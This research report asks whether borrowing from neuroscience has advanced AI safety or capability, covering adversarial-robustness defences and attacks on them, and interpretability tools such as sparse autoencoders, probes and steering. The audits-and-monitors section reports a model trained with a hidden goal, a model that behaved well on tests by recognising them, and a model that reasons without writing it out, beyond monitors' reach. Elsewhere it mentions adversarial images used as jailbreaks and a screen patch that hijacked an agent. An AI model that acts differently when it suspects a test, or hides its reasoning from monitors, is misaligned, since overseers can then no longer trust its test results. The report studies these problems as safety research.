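Developers can get the benefit of rehearsal without the risk by using it in their own training runs, testing the result, and releasing a model with fixed weights. Continual learning after release mainly adds capability, and it probably makes systems less safe until testing can keep up with it.

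### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** For replay, no. Lin published it before the best-known recordings and cited no research on the hippocampus. For elastic weight consolidation, yes, although its formula came from statistics.
2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** Replay would have come at the same time, and DeepMind would probably still have used it. Elastic weight consolidation might have come a year or two later.
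3. **What capability followed?** Replay made the Atari agent possible, and that agent helped to start the race between AI companies. Elastic weight consolidation has had little effect on leading systems.
4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** Researchers used rehearsal to preserve safe behaviour and weight protection to remove unwanted content. The second owes something to the mouse experiments, but it is a small result.

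## Making machine vision as robust as human vision

Mineault and colleagues cite ten works to show that neuroscience has already helped defend AI systems against doctored inputs, but two of them don't support that claim. One reports the discovery of the problem, and another studies adversarial training, the standard defence, which does not draw on neuroscience. Several groups did, however, build defences from recordings or models of the visual cortex.

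### How small changes fool a network

In one example from the roadmap, a standard network confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua "microwave" after a change that people can't see. Such adversarial examples are possible because a network adds up so many numbers. If a unit computes Σwᵢxᵢ, and an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by

ε Σ|wᵢ|

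A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, moving every input by only 0.01 raises the sum by about 1.5. For a whole network, the attacker takes many small steps:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∂L/∂x))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every input within ε of its original value. Training changes the weights to lower the loss L, while this attack changes the pixels to raise it.

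Digital images usually have 256 levels of brightness. A common test allows changes of up to eight levels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and up to four on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

Inputs that differ from the training data, such as images of a foggy road, can also cause errors without an attacker. This difference is called distribution shift.

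Human vision seemed a good source of defences for networks because people can recognise objects in fog and are not fooled by the tiny image changes that can make a network mislabel a chihuahua. Networks may be easier to fool because they learn any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people ignore. If so, training networks with brain recordings might steer them towards the patterns that animals use.

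### Training on recordings from mice and monkeys

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried this with mice. IARPA, the intelligence agency that had paid for brain mapping to improve AI algorithms, supported the work. The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, or V1. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images while matching these similarities:

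L = L_task + α[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

Arctanh stretches the scale near its ends, and α sets how much weight the mouse data gets. The raw recordings were too noisy to help much, so Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the responses and used its predictions instead.

With the strongest random noise added to the images, the network's accuracy was about 50%, compared with about 20% for a network trained the ordinary way. Deliberate attacks were a harder test, and the table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network, converted to brightness levels.

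| Training | Change needed, in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 |
| Matched to another network's features | 0.71 |
| Matched to shuffled mouse data | 0.77 |
| Matched to mouse data | 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 7.4 |

Shuffling destroys the information about which photographs looked alike to the mouse, yet the shuffled data produced more than half of the gain. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method fell far short of adversarial training, but pointed out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, specifically targets this kind of attack, and does worse against some others.

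In 2022 Joel Dapello and colleagues used monkeys, whose vision is closer to ours. They matched a network to 188 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Mineault and colleagues report that this raised the network's accuracy under one attack by 20.9 percentage points. But the attack changed each pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record.

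It isn't clear that such training needs brain data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) describes a similar method that takes its target similarities from the images' pixels and still makes networks more robust. Training with recordings from people hasn't improved robustness much. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports the results of training with EEG.

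### A simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 networks and found that the better a network's units predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey primary visual cortex (V1), the better the network tended to resist weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85). They then built what they knew about V1 directly into a network.

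Their VOneNet replaces a network's first layers with a fixed model of V1. At each position it has 512 filters, with angles and sizes drawn from measurements of real cells. Half behave like simple cells and half like complex cells. Each unit also adds random noise with a variance equal to its activity, because a real neuron's response to the same image varies in roughly this way. The remaining layers learn from ImageNet as usual. These are the percentages of images that each network classified correctly:

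| Network | Normal images | Attacked images | Images with noise, blur, fog and similar faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Trained on noisy and restyled images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

VOneNet is the best result for a brain-based defence. It nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on normal images. However, the attacks that limited the change to each pixel allowed at most one brightness level, while the adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to four. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how VOneNet would perform against stronger attacks, which adversarial training is meant to stop.

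Most of the protection also depended on the noise. When Dapello and colleagues removed it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, erasing most of the 34.7-point gain, while accuracy on normal images rose by 2.6 points. The filters mattered too, since adding the same noise to a standard network gave less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that neuron-like noise also protects networks that process sound, and that it similarly lowers their accuracy on clean inputs.

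Engineers were already using noise as a defence without copying neurons. In randomized smoothing, for instance, a network classifies many noisy copies of an image and the most common answer is used, which gives a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently small changes to the image won't change the result. Neuroscience supplied a good design for the noise and the filters, but engineers would have had the general idea without it.

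### A defence modelled on eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew on the way eyes move. Small involuntary movements keep shifting the image on the retina, and larger ones bring objects in and out of sharp focus. To imitate this, they gave a network four copies of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random shifts, noise and changes of colour. They also took a prediction from each of several layers of the network, because an attack that fools the final layer often fails to fool earlier ones. They combined the predictions using CrossMax, a rule inspired by auctions that prevents any single layer from dominating.

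They reported that, without adversarial training, the network achieved robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The CIFAR-10 result was close to the best anyone had achieved. When they attacked the network without limiting how much the images could change, the altered images looked to people like the target category, which suggested that the network's vision was closer to human vision.

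*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of this robustness was only apparent. Attackers follow the slope of the loss, which CrossMax and the random changes made jagged and misleading. The researchers designed attacks against a version that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, averaging the slopes over many random draws, and then used those attacks on the original. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is below 72% because they used the publicly released code, which trains a smaller model.

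An earlier version of the evaluation, by some of the same researchers, had a bug that allowed changes larger than the agreed limit. Fort found the bug, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. Zhang and colleagues concluded that arguments from human vision can help build intuition but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

This biology-inspired defence also turned out to be useful for attackers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used its multiple resolutions to make doctored images that fooled large commercial models too. They described these images as early versions of jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Publishing such attacks can also help defenders.

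### Are the brain's own neurons robust?

All these projects assume that the brain has robustness worth copying. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by running adversarial attacks on a monkey's neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in IT and fitted a network to predict the responses. They used the network to design image changes predicted to disturb each site, showed the images to the monkey, and retrained the network on the results. They repeated this cycle over six days.

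The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. Their true sensitivity could be higher, because the researchers used an imperfect model of the neurons to guide their attacks. After a barely visible change to pictures of dogs, one site responded to them as strongly as it did to pictures from the category that normally drew its strongest response.

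Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog objected in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (2022) that this doesn't show whether the monkey's vision is fragile. A system can be robust even if its individual units aren't, and Guo and colleagues had not shown that the monkey mistook a dog for anything else. Guo and colleagues had themselves suggested that groups of neurons might correct individual neurons' errors. If so, a network that copies individual neurons may copy their fragility without copying whatever corrects it.

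### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training creates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[max L(θ, x + δ)]

where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ, and E averages over the training images. Zhang and colleagues write that nearly all other defences without a mathematical guarantee have failed under stronger attacks.

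Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million artificial images. This is impressive compared with the brain-based methods but poor for a task so easy that standard networks get nearly every normal image right. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the era's leading chips. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some changes made a horse, for example, look like something else.

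So there is still room for a better idea, perhaps from neuroscience. But networks that resist attacks don't necessarily see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time. The four networks' scores had to average 50%, because exactly one network in each pair must match any given choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. They matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

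Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted responses in monkey V1 better than standard networks did. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found no such improvement for later visual areas in monkeys, including IT.

### How much brain data would it take?

Mineault and colleagues hope to do better with sensory digital twins, which are networks trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees or hears. If a twin became accurate enough, researchers could study what makes it robust, or train other networks to copy it.

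They combined data from ten studies of vision and fitted a curve for how accuracy grows with recording time t:

share of predictable variation explained = σ(a log t + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

By this estimate, explaining 80% would take 3 hours of recording in monkey V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in monkey V4, a later visual area. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, so V4 would require combining sessions or using implants that stay in place.

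These figures make the project seem closer than it is. They apply to test images that resemble the training images, where robustness matters least. They also describe how well a twin predicts single neurons. A twin has a shared core, which processes the image, and a separate readout for each neuron. To transfer robustness, engineers would need the core, which improves much more slowly with data. In one set of mouse data, Mineault and colleagues estimated a slope a of 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, going from 50% to 80% takes about 3.4 times as much data for a readout but about 10,000 times as much for a core, counting both hours and neurons. Researchers can pool data from different mice, but they would still need a lot of them.

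Mineault and colleagues did not estimate how much recording time robustness itself would require. Instead, in simulations, they trained a network to match the internal activity of an already robust network that stood in for the brain. On a simple artificial task with little training data, accuracy under attack was 45% with ordinary training, 62% with matching and 68% with adversarial training. Adding matching to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most one more percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually vanished as they added noise to the activity, and real recordings are noisy.

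Although their document favours the approach, they concluded that the direct route from brain data to robustness is "rather narrow". They noted that most earlier studies had compared brain-trained networks with undefended ones instead of with the best defences. They recommended recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, since existing datasets mostly cover normal ones.

### Human judgements and brain scans

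Some newer projects use people's judgments about images instead of recordings from neurons. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues published a method that starts with people picking the odd one out of three pictures. They trained a model to imitate these choices, used it to label a much larger set of images, and fine-tuned several vision models on those labels. The fine-tuned models agreed more closely with people, learned new categories from fewer examples and were more robust to distribution shift.

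In work presented the same year, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva fine-tuned speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The models got better at tasks that depend on the meaning of speech.

These results are more encouraging than most of the work on adversarial attacks, but they concern capability at least as much as safety. A model that learns from fewer examples and performs better on speech tasks is a better product, whether or not it is safer. The odd-one-out method counts as neuroscience only under the roadmap's broad definition, because it uses only behavioural data.

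### Is robustness safety or capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond general capability. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on several capability tests, and put every test on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. The result is each model's capability score.
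3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, capability tests for chat models have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. If a safety benchmark's correlation is that high, developers can raise their safety scores just by building bigger models, and may then present ordinary progress as safety work.

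Language models' scores on robustness tests made of fixed collections of tricky sentences rose strongly with capability, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not. Ren and colleagues also cite some robustness methods as examples of work that improves safety without necessarily raising general capability.

For vision models, the capability score here is accuracy on normal ImageNet images. In the VOneNet table, which lists a standard network and three defended ones, the correlation between this score and accuracy on attacked images is −100%, because the networks rank in exactly the reverse order on the two. But for the four adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make their images, the correlation is +100%. The weakest gets 71.0% of normal images and 42.2% of attacked ones right, the strongest gets 79.7% and 62.3%, and the two in between rank in the same order on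 both.

Four networks are a tiny sample, but the contradiction is easy to explain. Larger and better-trained networks perform better overall, so general progress also raises robustness. But adding a defence to a given network usually lowers its accuracy, a loss that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as hidden. A funder pays for a defence, so the negative correlation is more relevant here. It suggests that work on deliberate attacks mostly serves safety, and that companies have a commercial reason to neglect it.

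The work still matters for today's systems. In 2025 Lukas Aichberger and colleagues showed that a doctored patch of an image on a computer screen could make an AI agent carry out an attacker's commands. But robust vision would also help people who use AI to watch others. Fawkes, a program from the University of Chicago, alters photographs slightly to confuse face recognition, and a sufficiently robust system would recognize the faces anyway.

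Robustness to distribution shift is much closer to capability. Carmakers want cars that can drive in fog, and armies want drones that can recognize a vehicle in dust. Companies will pay for this kind of reliability even without grants.

### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** Yes, for VOneNet and the networks trained on recordings. Eye movements inspired part of the multi-resolution ensemble. Adversarial training took nothing from neuroscience.
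2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** VOneNet might not exist in anything like its present form. The strongest defences would have come at the same time.
3. **What capability followed?** Very little from the defences against attacks. Fine-tuning on human judgements and brain scans has made some models more useful.
4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** The brain-based defences needed it, but their measured gains were mostly against very weak attacks, and adversarial training remains well ahead.

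## Interpretability methods borrowed from neuroscience

Researchers who study how trained networks work have much the same problem as neuroscientists. Both want to find out what a large number of connected units do, when nobody designed those units individually. Some interpretability researchers call their work the neuroscience of artificial networks. If neuroscience has helped AI safety, it has probably done so here, because a method can explain a network without improving its performance. But two fields with the same problem can also invent the same tools independently.

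### Tools that the two fields share

The clearest case of borrowing is the tuning curve, a graph of how strongly a cell responds as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used tuning curves on a convolutional network that labels photographs. As Mineault and colleagues describe it, the OpenAI team first generated images that most excited certain units and collected the photographs that excited them most. Both suggested that the units detected curves. They then drew artificial curves, varied their angle and curvature, and found a family of units that preferred similar curvatures at different angles. Finally, they wrote a program to set the weights of a replacement circuit, which behaved much like the original.

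Hubel and Wiesel would have recognized most of these steps, and Cammarata and colleagues credited the tuning curves to vision research. But no neuroscientist can yet carry out the last step in a mammal's brain.

The case that AI researchers borrowed lesioning, or deliberate damage, from neuroscience is weaker. They damage a network by setting some of its units to zero, which they call ablation. Allen Newell took the word from biology in 1974, when he proposed removing parts of speech-recognition programs to see how much each contributed. But programmers would probably try deleting a piece of code to learn what it does even without biology's example.

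Activation patching, a newer technique, has no close equivalent in brain research. Researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. They replaced Bob with Vanessa in a second version, then copied activity between the two runs to find which parts of it carried the name. They describe patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics.

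Steering resembles electrical stimulation. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated cells in a monkey's brain that preferred one direction of motion, and the monkey more often reported seeing dots move that way. To steer a language model, researchers take its average activity on one set of prompts, subtract its average on a contrasting set, and add the difference v to the activity x in later runs:

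x ← x + c·v

where c sets the strength. This owes at least as much to arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But Andy Zou and colleagues, who grouped such methods together as "representation engineering" in 2023, said that they also drew on cognitive neuroscience, and in particular on the idea that meaning lies in patterns across many cells.

Linear probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect something, such as a harmful request. Neuroscientists call this approach decoding when they apply it to brain activity. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues used patterns in fMRI scans to tell whether people were looking at faces, houses or other objects. Both fields took their classifiers from statistics.

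| In neuroscience | In AI | Main source of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Tuning curves of artificial units | Vision research |
| Lesions | Ablation | Ordinary programming, with a name from biology |
| No close equivalent | Activation patching | Statistics |
| Electrical stimulation | Steering | Word-vector arithmetic, with some influence from neuroscience |
| Decoding | Linear probes | Statistics |
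| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders | Vision research, by way of machine learning |

Mineault and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. Many of its remaining methods deal with noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem that AI researchers don't have.

### Sparse coding

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field of Cornell University asked why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to bars and edges at all. They suspected that the cells describe natural scenes in a way that keeps few of them active at a time. To test this, they cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of landscapes. They treated each patch I as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and looked for the patterns and activities that minimize

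E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first part adds up the squared error over all pixels, so it is small if the patterns reproduce the patch well. The second part is a sparsity penalty, where S grows with the size of the activity, such as |a|, and λ sets how much sparsity matters. The program found the best activities for each patch with the patterns held fixed, then changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeated these two steps.

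Most of the 192 patterns the program learned were small stripes, each at one angle and in one place, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, even though Olshausen and Field hadn't built in anything about edges. This showed that one simple goal could account for a good deal of what Hubel and Wiesel had found, though it doesn't prove that the brain minimizes E.

### Separating overlapping features

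Single neurons in language models are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. This can work if few features are active at once.

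A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It takes the model's activity x, computes a strength cᵢ for each feature, and rebuilds the activity from the features' directions dᵢ, which all have length 1:

c = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimize

|x − x̂|² + α Σᵢ cᵢ

This is Olshausen and Field's objective, with a model's activity in place of a patch of landscape.

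A layer with two neurons might represent two features, French text with direction (0.8, 0.6) and legal language with direction (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons would then respond to both features.

| Text | Neurons' activity | Sum | Features' strengths | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | (4, 3) | 7 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| English contract | (3, 4) | 7 | (0, 5) | 5 |
| French contract | (7, 7) | 14 | (5, 5) | 10 |

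The neurons and the features both describe the activity exactly, so the error alone doesn't distinguish them. The penalty is lower for the features because their strengths have smaller sums. The autoencoder can compute the strengths as c₁ = (20x₁ − 15x₂)/7 and c₂ = (20x₂ − 15x₁)/7. For the French novel, c₁ = (80 − 45)/7 = 5 and c₂ = (60 − 60)/7 = 0.

The same approach works with thousands of features. The point (4, 3) is 5 from zero, so no combination of directions of length 1 can reach it with a sum below 5. But the same geometry means that an autoencoder with spare capacity can lower its penalty by adding a separate feature for French contracts, since the French contract is only 9.9 from zero and the two features need a sum of 10. This is a problem because the penalty favors short descriptions, which may not match the concepts the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*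 (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) discusses other problems with the method.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons, and looked most closely at 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. When they compared two language models trained from different random starting points, the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features and then predict from the descriptions when each would be active. Sparse features were easier to describe than those from other methods, but this advantage almost disappeared by the model's last layer.

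In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

### How much sparse autoencoders owe to the brain

The papers differ on where the method came from. Cunningham and colleagues say their problem is equivalent to one Olshausen and Field described in 1997. Bricken's Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), says the method builds directly on research into how the brain represents images. By contrast, the short history of sparse autoencoders in *Position* (2025) credits machine-learning work from 2011, and Kantamneni and Engels (2025) cite papers on language models from 2018 and 2021. Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* mentions neuroscience, machine learning and statistics together.

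These accounts overlap, because some of the machine-learning work also started from the visual cortex. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2006 paper by Honglak Lee, Andrew Ng and others, who developed faster algorithms for sparse coding and used them to explain some behaviour of cells in the visual cortex. OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders traces the use of a few entries from a fixed dictionary to signal processing in 1993, and the idea of learning the dictionary from data to Olshausen and Field.

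Neuroscience came first and shaped dictionary learning, but it probably didn't speed up its development much. Geophysicists were already using the |a| penalty in the 1970s, and signal-processing engineers had their own reasons to want better dictionaries. Even if dictionary learning had arrived ten years later, it would have been ready well before anybody needed it for language models. After Anthropic suggested it as a remedy for superposition in 2022, three groups were working on sparse autoencoders within about a year.

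Bricken and colleagues also tried a language model whose own neurons are rarely active, which is closer to the brain. Its neurons didn't have clear meanings, and the researchers explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Because training reduces the loss, it tends to produce a neuron that fires for two kinds of input.

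### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the 6502 used in early Apple and Atari machines. They simulated it running three games, recorded its 3,510 transistors, plotted tuning curves and disabled the transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games, but none is specific to a game. They do small, general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers. Jonas and Kording found many patterns, but these didn't explain how the chip works.

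The usual reply is that AI researchers have much better access to their networks than neuroscientists have to brains. As Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. But Jonas and Kording had nearly the same access to their chip, and their methods still didn't explain how it processed information. Anthropic also says that its complete recordings of single neurons were hard to interpret.

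Access to a system's internals lets researchers catch wrong explanations. Someone who believed that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong could remove them and check whether a new game still ran. The handwritten curve circuit was a test of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku had selected "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line. When they replaced "rabbit" with "green" inside the model, it wrote a different line that ended in "green". This is better evidence than anything in the microprocessor study, though the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

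### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Researchers can also test an interpretability tool by using it for a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 by training detectors for harmful requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which can rely on any pattern in the model's activity.

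They found the opposite. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompts. A detector that used one sparse feature couldn't fit its own training examples, and one that used about 20 fitted them but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they read the autoencoder's copy of the activity instead of the original, so the autoencoder was discarding useful information. OpenAI had run into the same problem on a larger scale. When its researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's copy in 2024, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

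DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and Engels found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders, even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in data.

*Position* argues that people should use sparse autoencoders to discover things they didn't know to look for. DeepMind's experience gives this some support. Smith and colleagues learned from sparse features that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned this difference instead of harmfulness. Later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called the autoencoders powerful for discovery, but recommended building a dataset whenever researchers know what they want to study.

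### Audits and monitors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But searching the training data by meaning also worked well, which weakens the exercise as evidence for the autoencoders.

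Interpretability made a clearer difference before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the test results had been falsely reassuring. The best vector came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

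More recent tools turn internal activity into words. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new research, natural language autoencoders revealed during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Anthropic introduced it in *A Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), whose title alludes to a theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. The tool itself works by averaging many derivatives of the model's computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by sorting activity into clusters and discarding those that gave poor readings.

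Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, which had proved difficult. The team now prefers work that will help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating the networks' activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitors that run on its products. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

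Lindsey also says this work is urgent because people who monitor only a model's written reasoning will miss more with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers now use interpretability for practical safety work, but they rely mostly on probes, steering and translation into text, which draw fairly little on neuroscience. Sparse autoencoders, which draw on it the most, have disappointed many of the people who worked on them.

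### Neuroscientists on interpretability teams

Interpretability has also drawn researchers with training in neuroscience. Lindsey has a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience from Columbia University. Bricken worked with Olshausen, visited a theoretical neuroscience institute at Berkeley and took a residency at Anthropic. Gershman, who doubts that the brain has taught AI researchers much, was on Bricken's thesis committee.

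People who have spent years designing experiments on a system they can't fully explain are probably useful on these teams. It's harder to say what would have happened without them. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work, and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, didn't come from neuroscience. Bricken writes of first becoming interested in both neuroscience and AI after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, so someone with that interest might have reached interpretability by another route. Still, Lindsey's team produced the Sonnet 4.5 result, and training in neuroscience may be a larger contribution than any single borrowed method.

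The same training can also contribute to capabilities. Another chapter of Bricken's thesis uses the structure of the cerebellum to help networks learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

### Spillover into capabilities

The best-documented spillover from interpretability to capabilities began with induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. These attention heads find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on induction heads to work out why alternatives to attention that need less computation wrote worse text, and designed a layer that could do the task. A successor called Hyena (2023) matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on passages of about 2,000 words or word pieces. Dao and Albert Gu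 tested their Mamba architecture on the same kind of task, and Nvidia has since built Mamba layers into its Nemotron models.

Vision transformers benefited too. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed strange spikes in the models' attention maps and concluded that the models were using uninformative patches of the image as scratch space. Giving them a few blank slots for this purpose improved the results, and Meta's DINOv3 has such slots.

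These are real gains in capability, but they came from inspecting transformers, and neither needed a finding about the brain. Comparable gains from sparse autoencoders are hard to find. Interpretability may have a larger commercial effect through monitoring, because companies will give AI agents more freedom if they can catch bad behaviour early. RLHF had a similar side effect when it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, although no monitor has yet increased sales as much.

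### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did a brain finding come first and shape the method?** Yes, for tuning curves and sparse autoencoders. Steering owes something to neuroscience, while patching and probes came mainly from statistics.
2. **How much later would the method have come without it?** Sparse autoencoders might have come up to a year later. Probes and patching would have come at the same time.
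3. **What capability followed?** Very little from the borrowed methods. Other interpretability research contributed to cheaper alternatives to attention and better vision transformers.
4. **What safety work followed, and did it need the neuroscience?** Researchers audited models before release and built monitors for their internal activity. Most of this would have happened anyway, though some of the people who did it trained as neuroscientists.

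## Reward circuits, connectomes and brain emulation

The dopamine recordings helped explain how the brain learns from rewards, but not how it decides what is rewarding. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that finding out how the brain computes its rewards would help make AI safe and do little to speed up its development. This is the most developed argument that part of neuroscience helps safety more than capabilities. Most of the research he calls for hasn't been done yet, so there are fewer results to judge the argument by than there were for robustness or interpretability.

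### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It learns from scratch during the animal's life, much like a neural network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its evolved circuits run reflexes such as swallowing and supply innate drives such as hunger. In reinforcement learning terms, the steering subsystem computes the reward and the learning subsystem learns to obtain it.

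Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the safety roadmap, adopts this division in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In 2016, he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific objectives for training different parts of the cortex.

Genetic surveys of the mouse brain give the division some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety of neurons is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. They relate the number of cell types K in a region to its number of neurons N by a power law:

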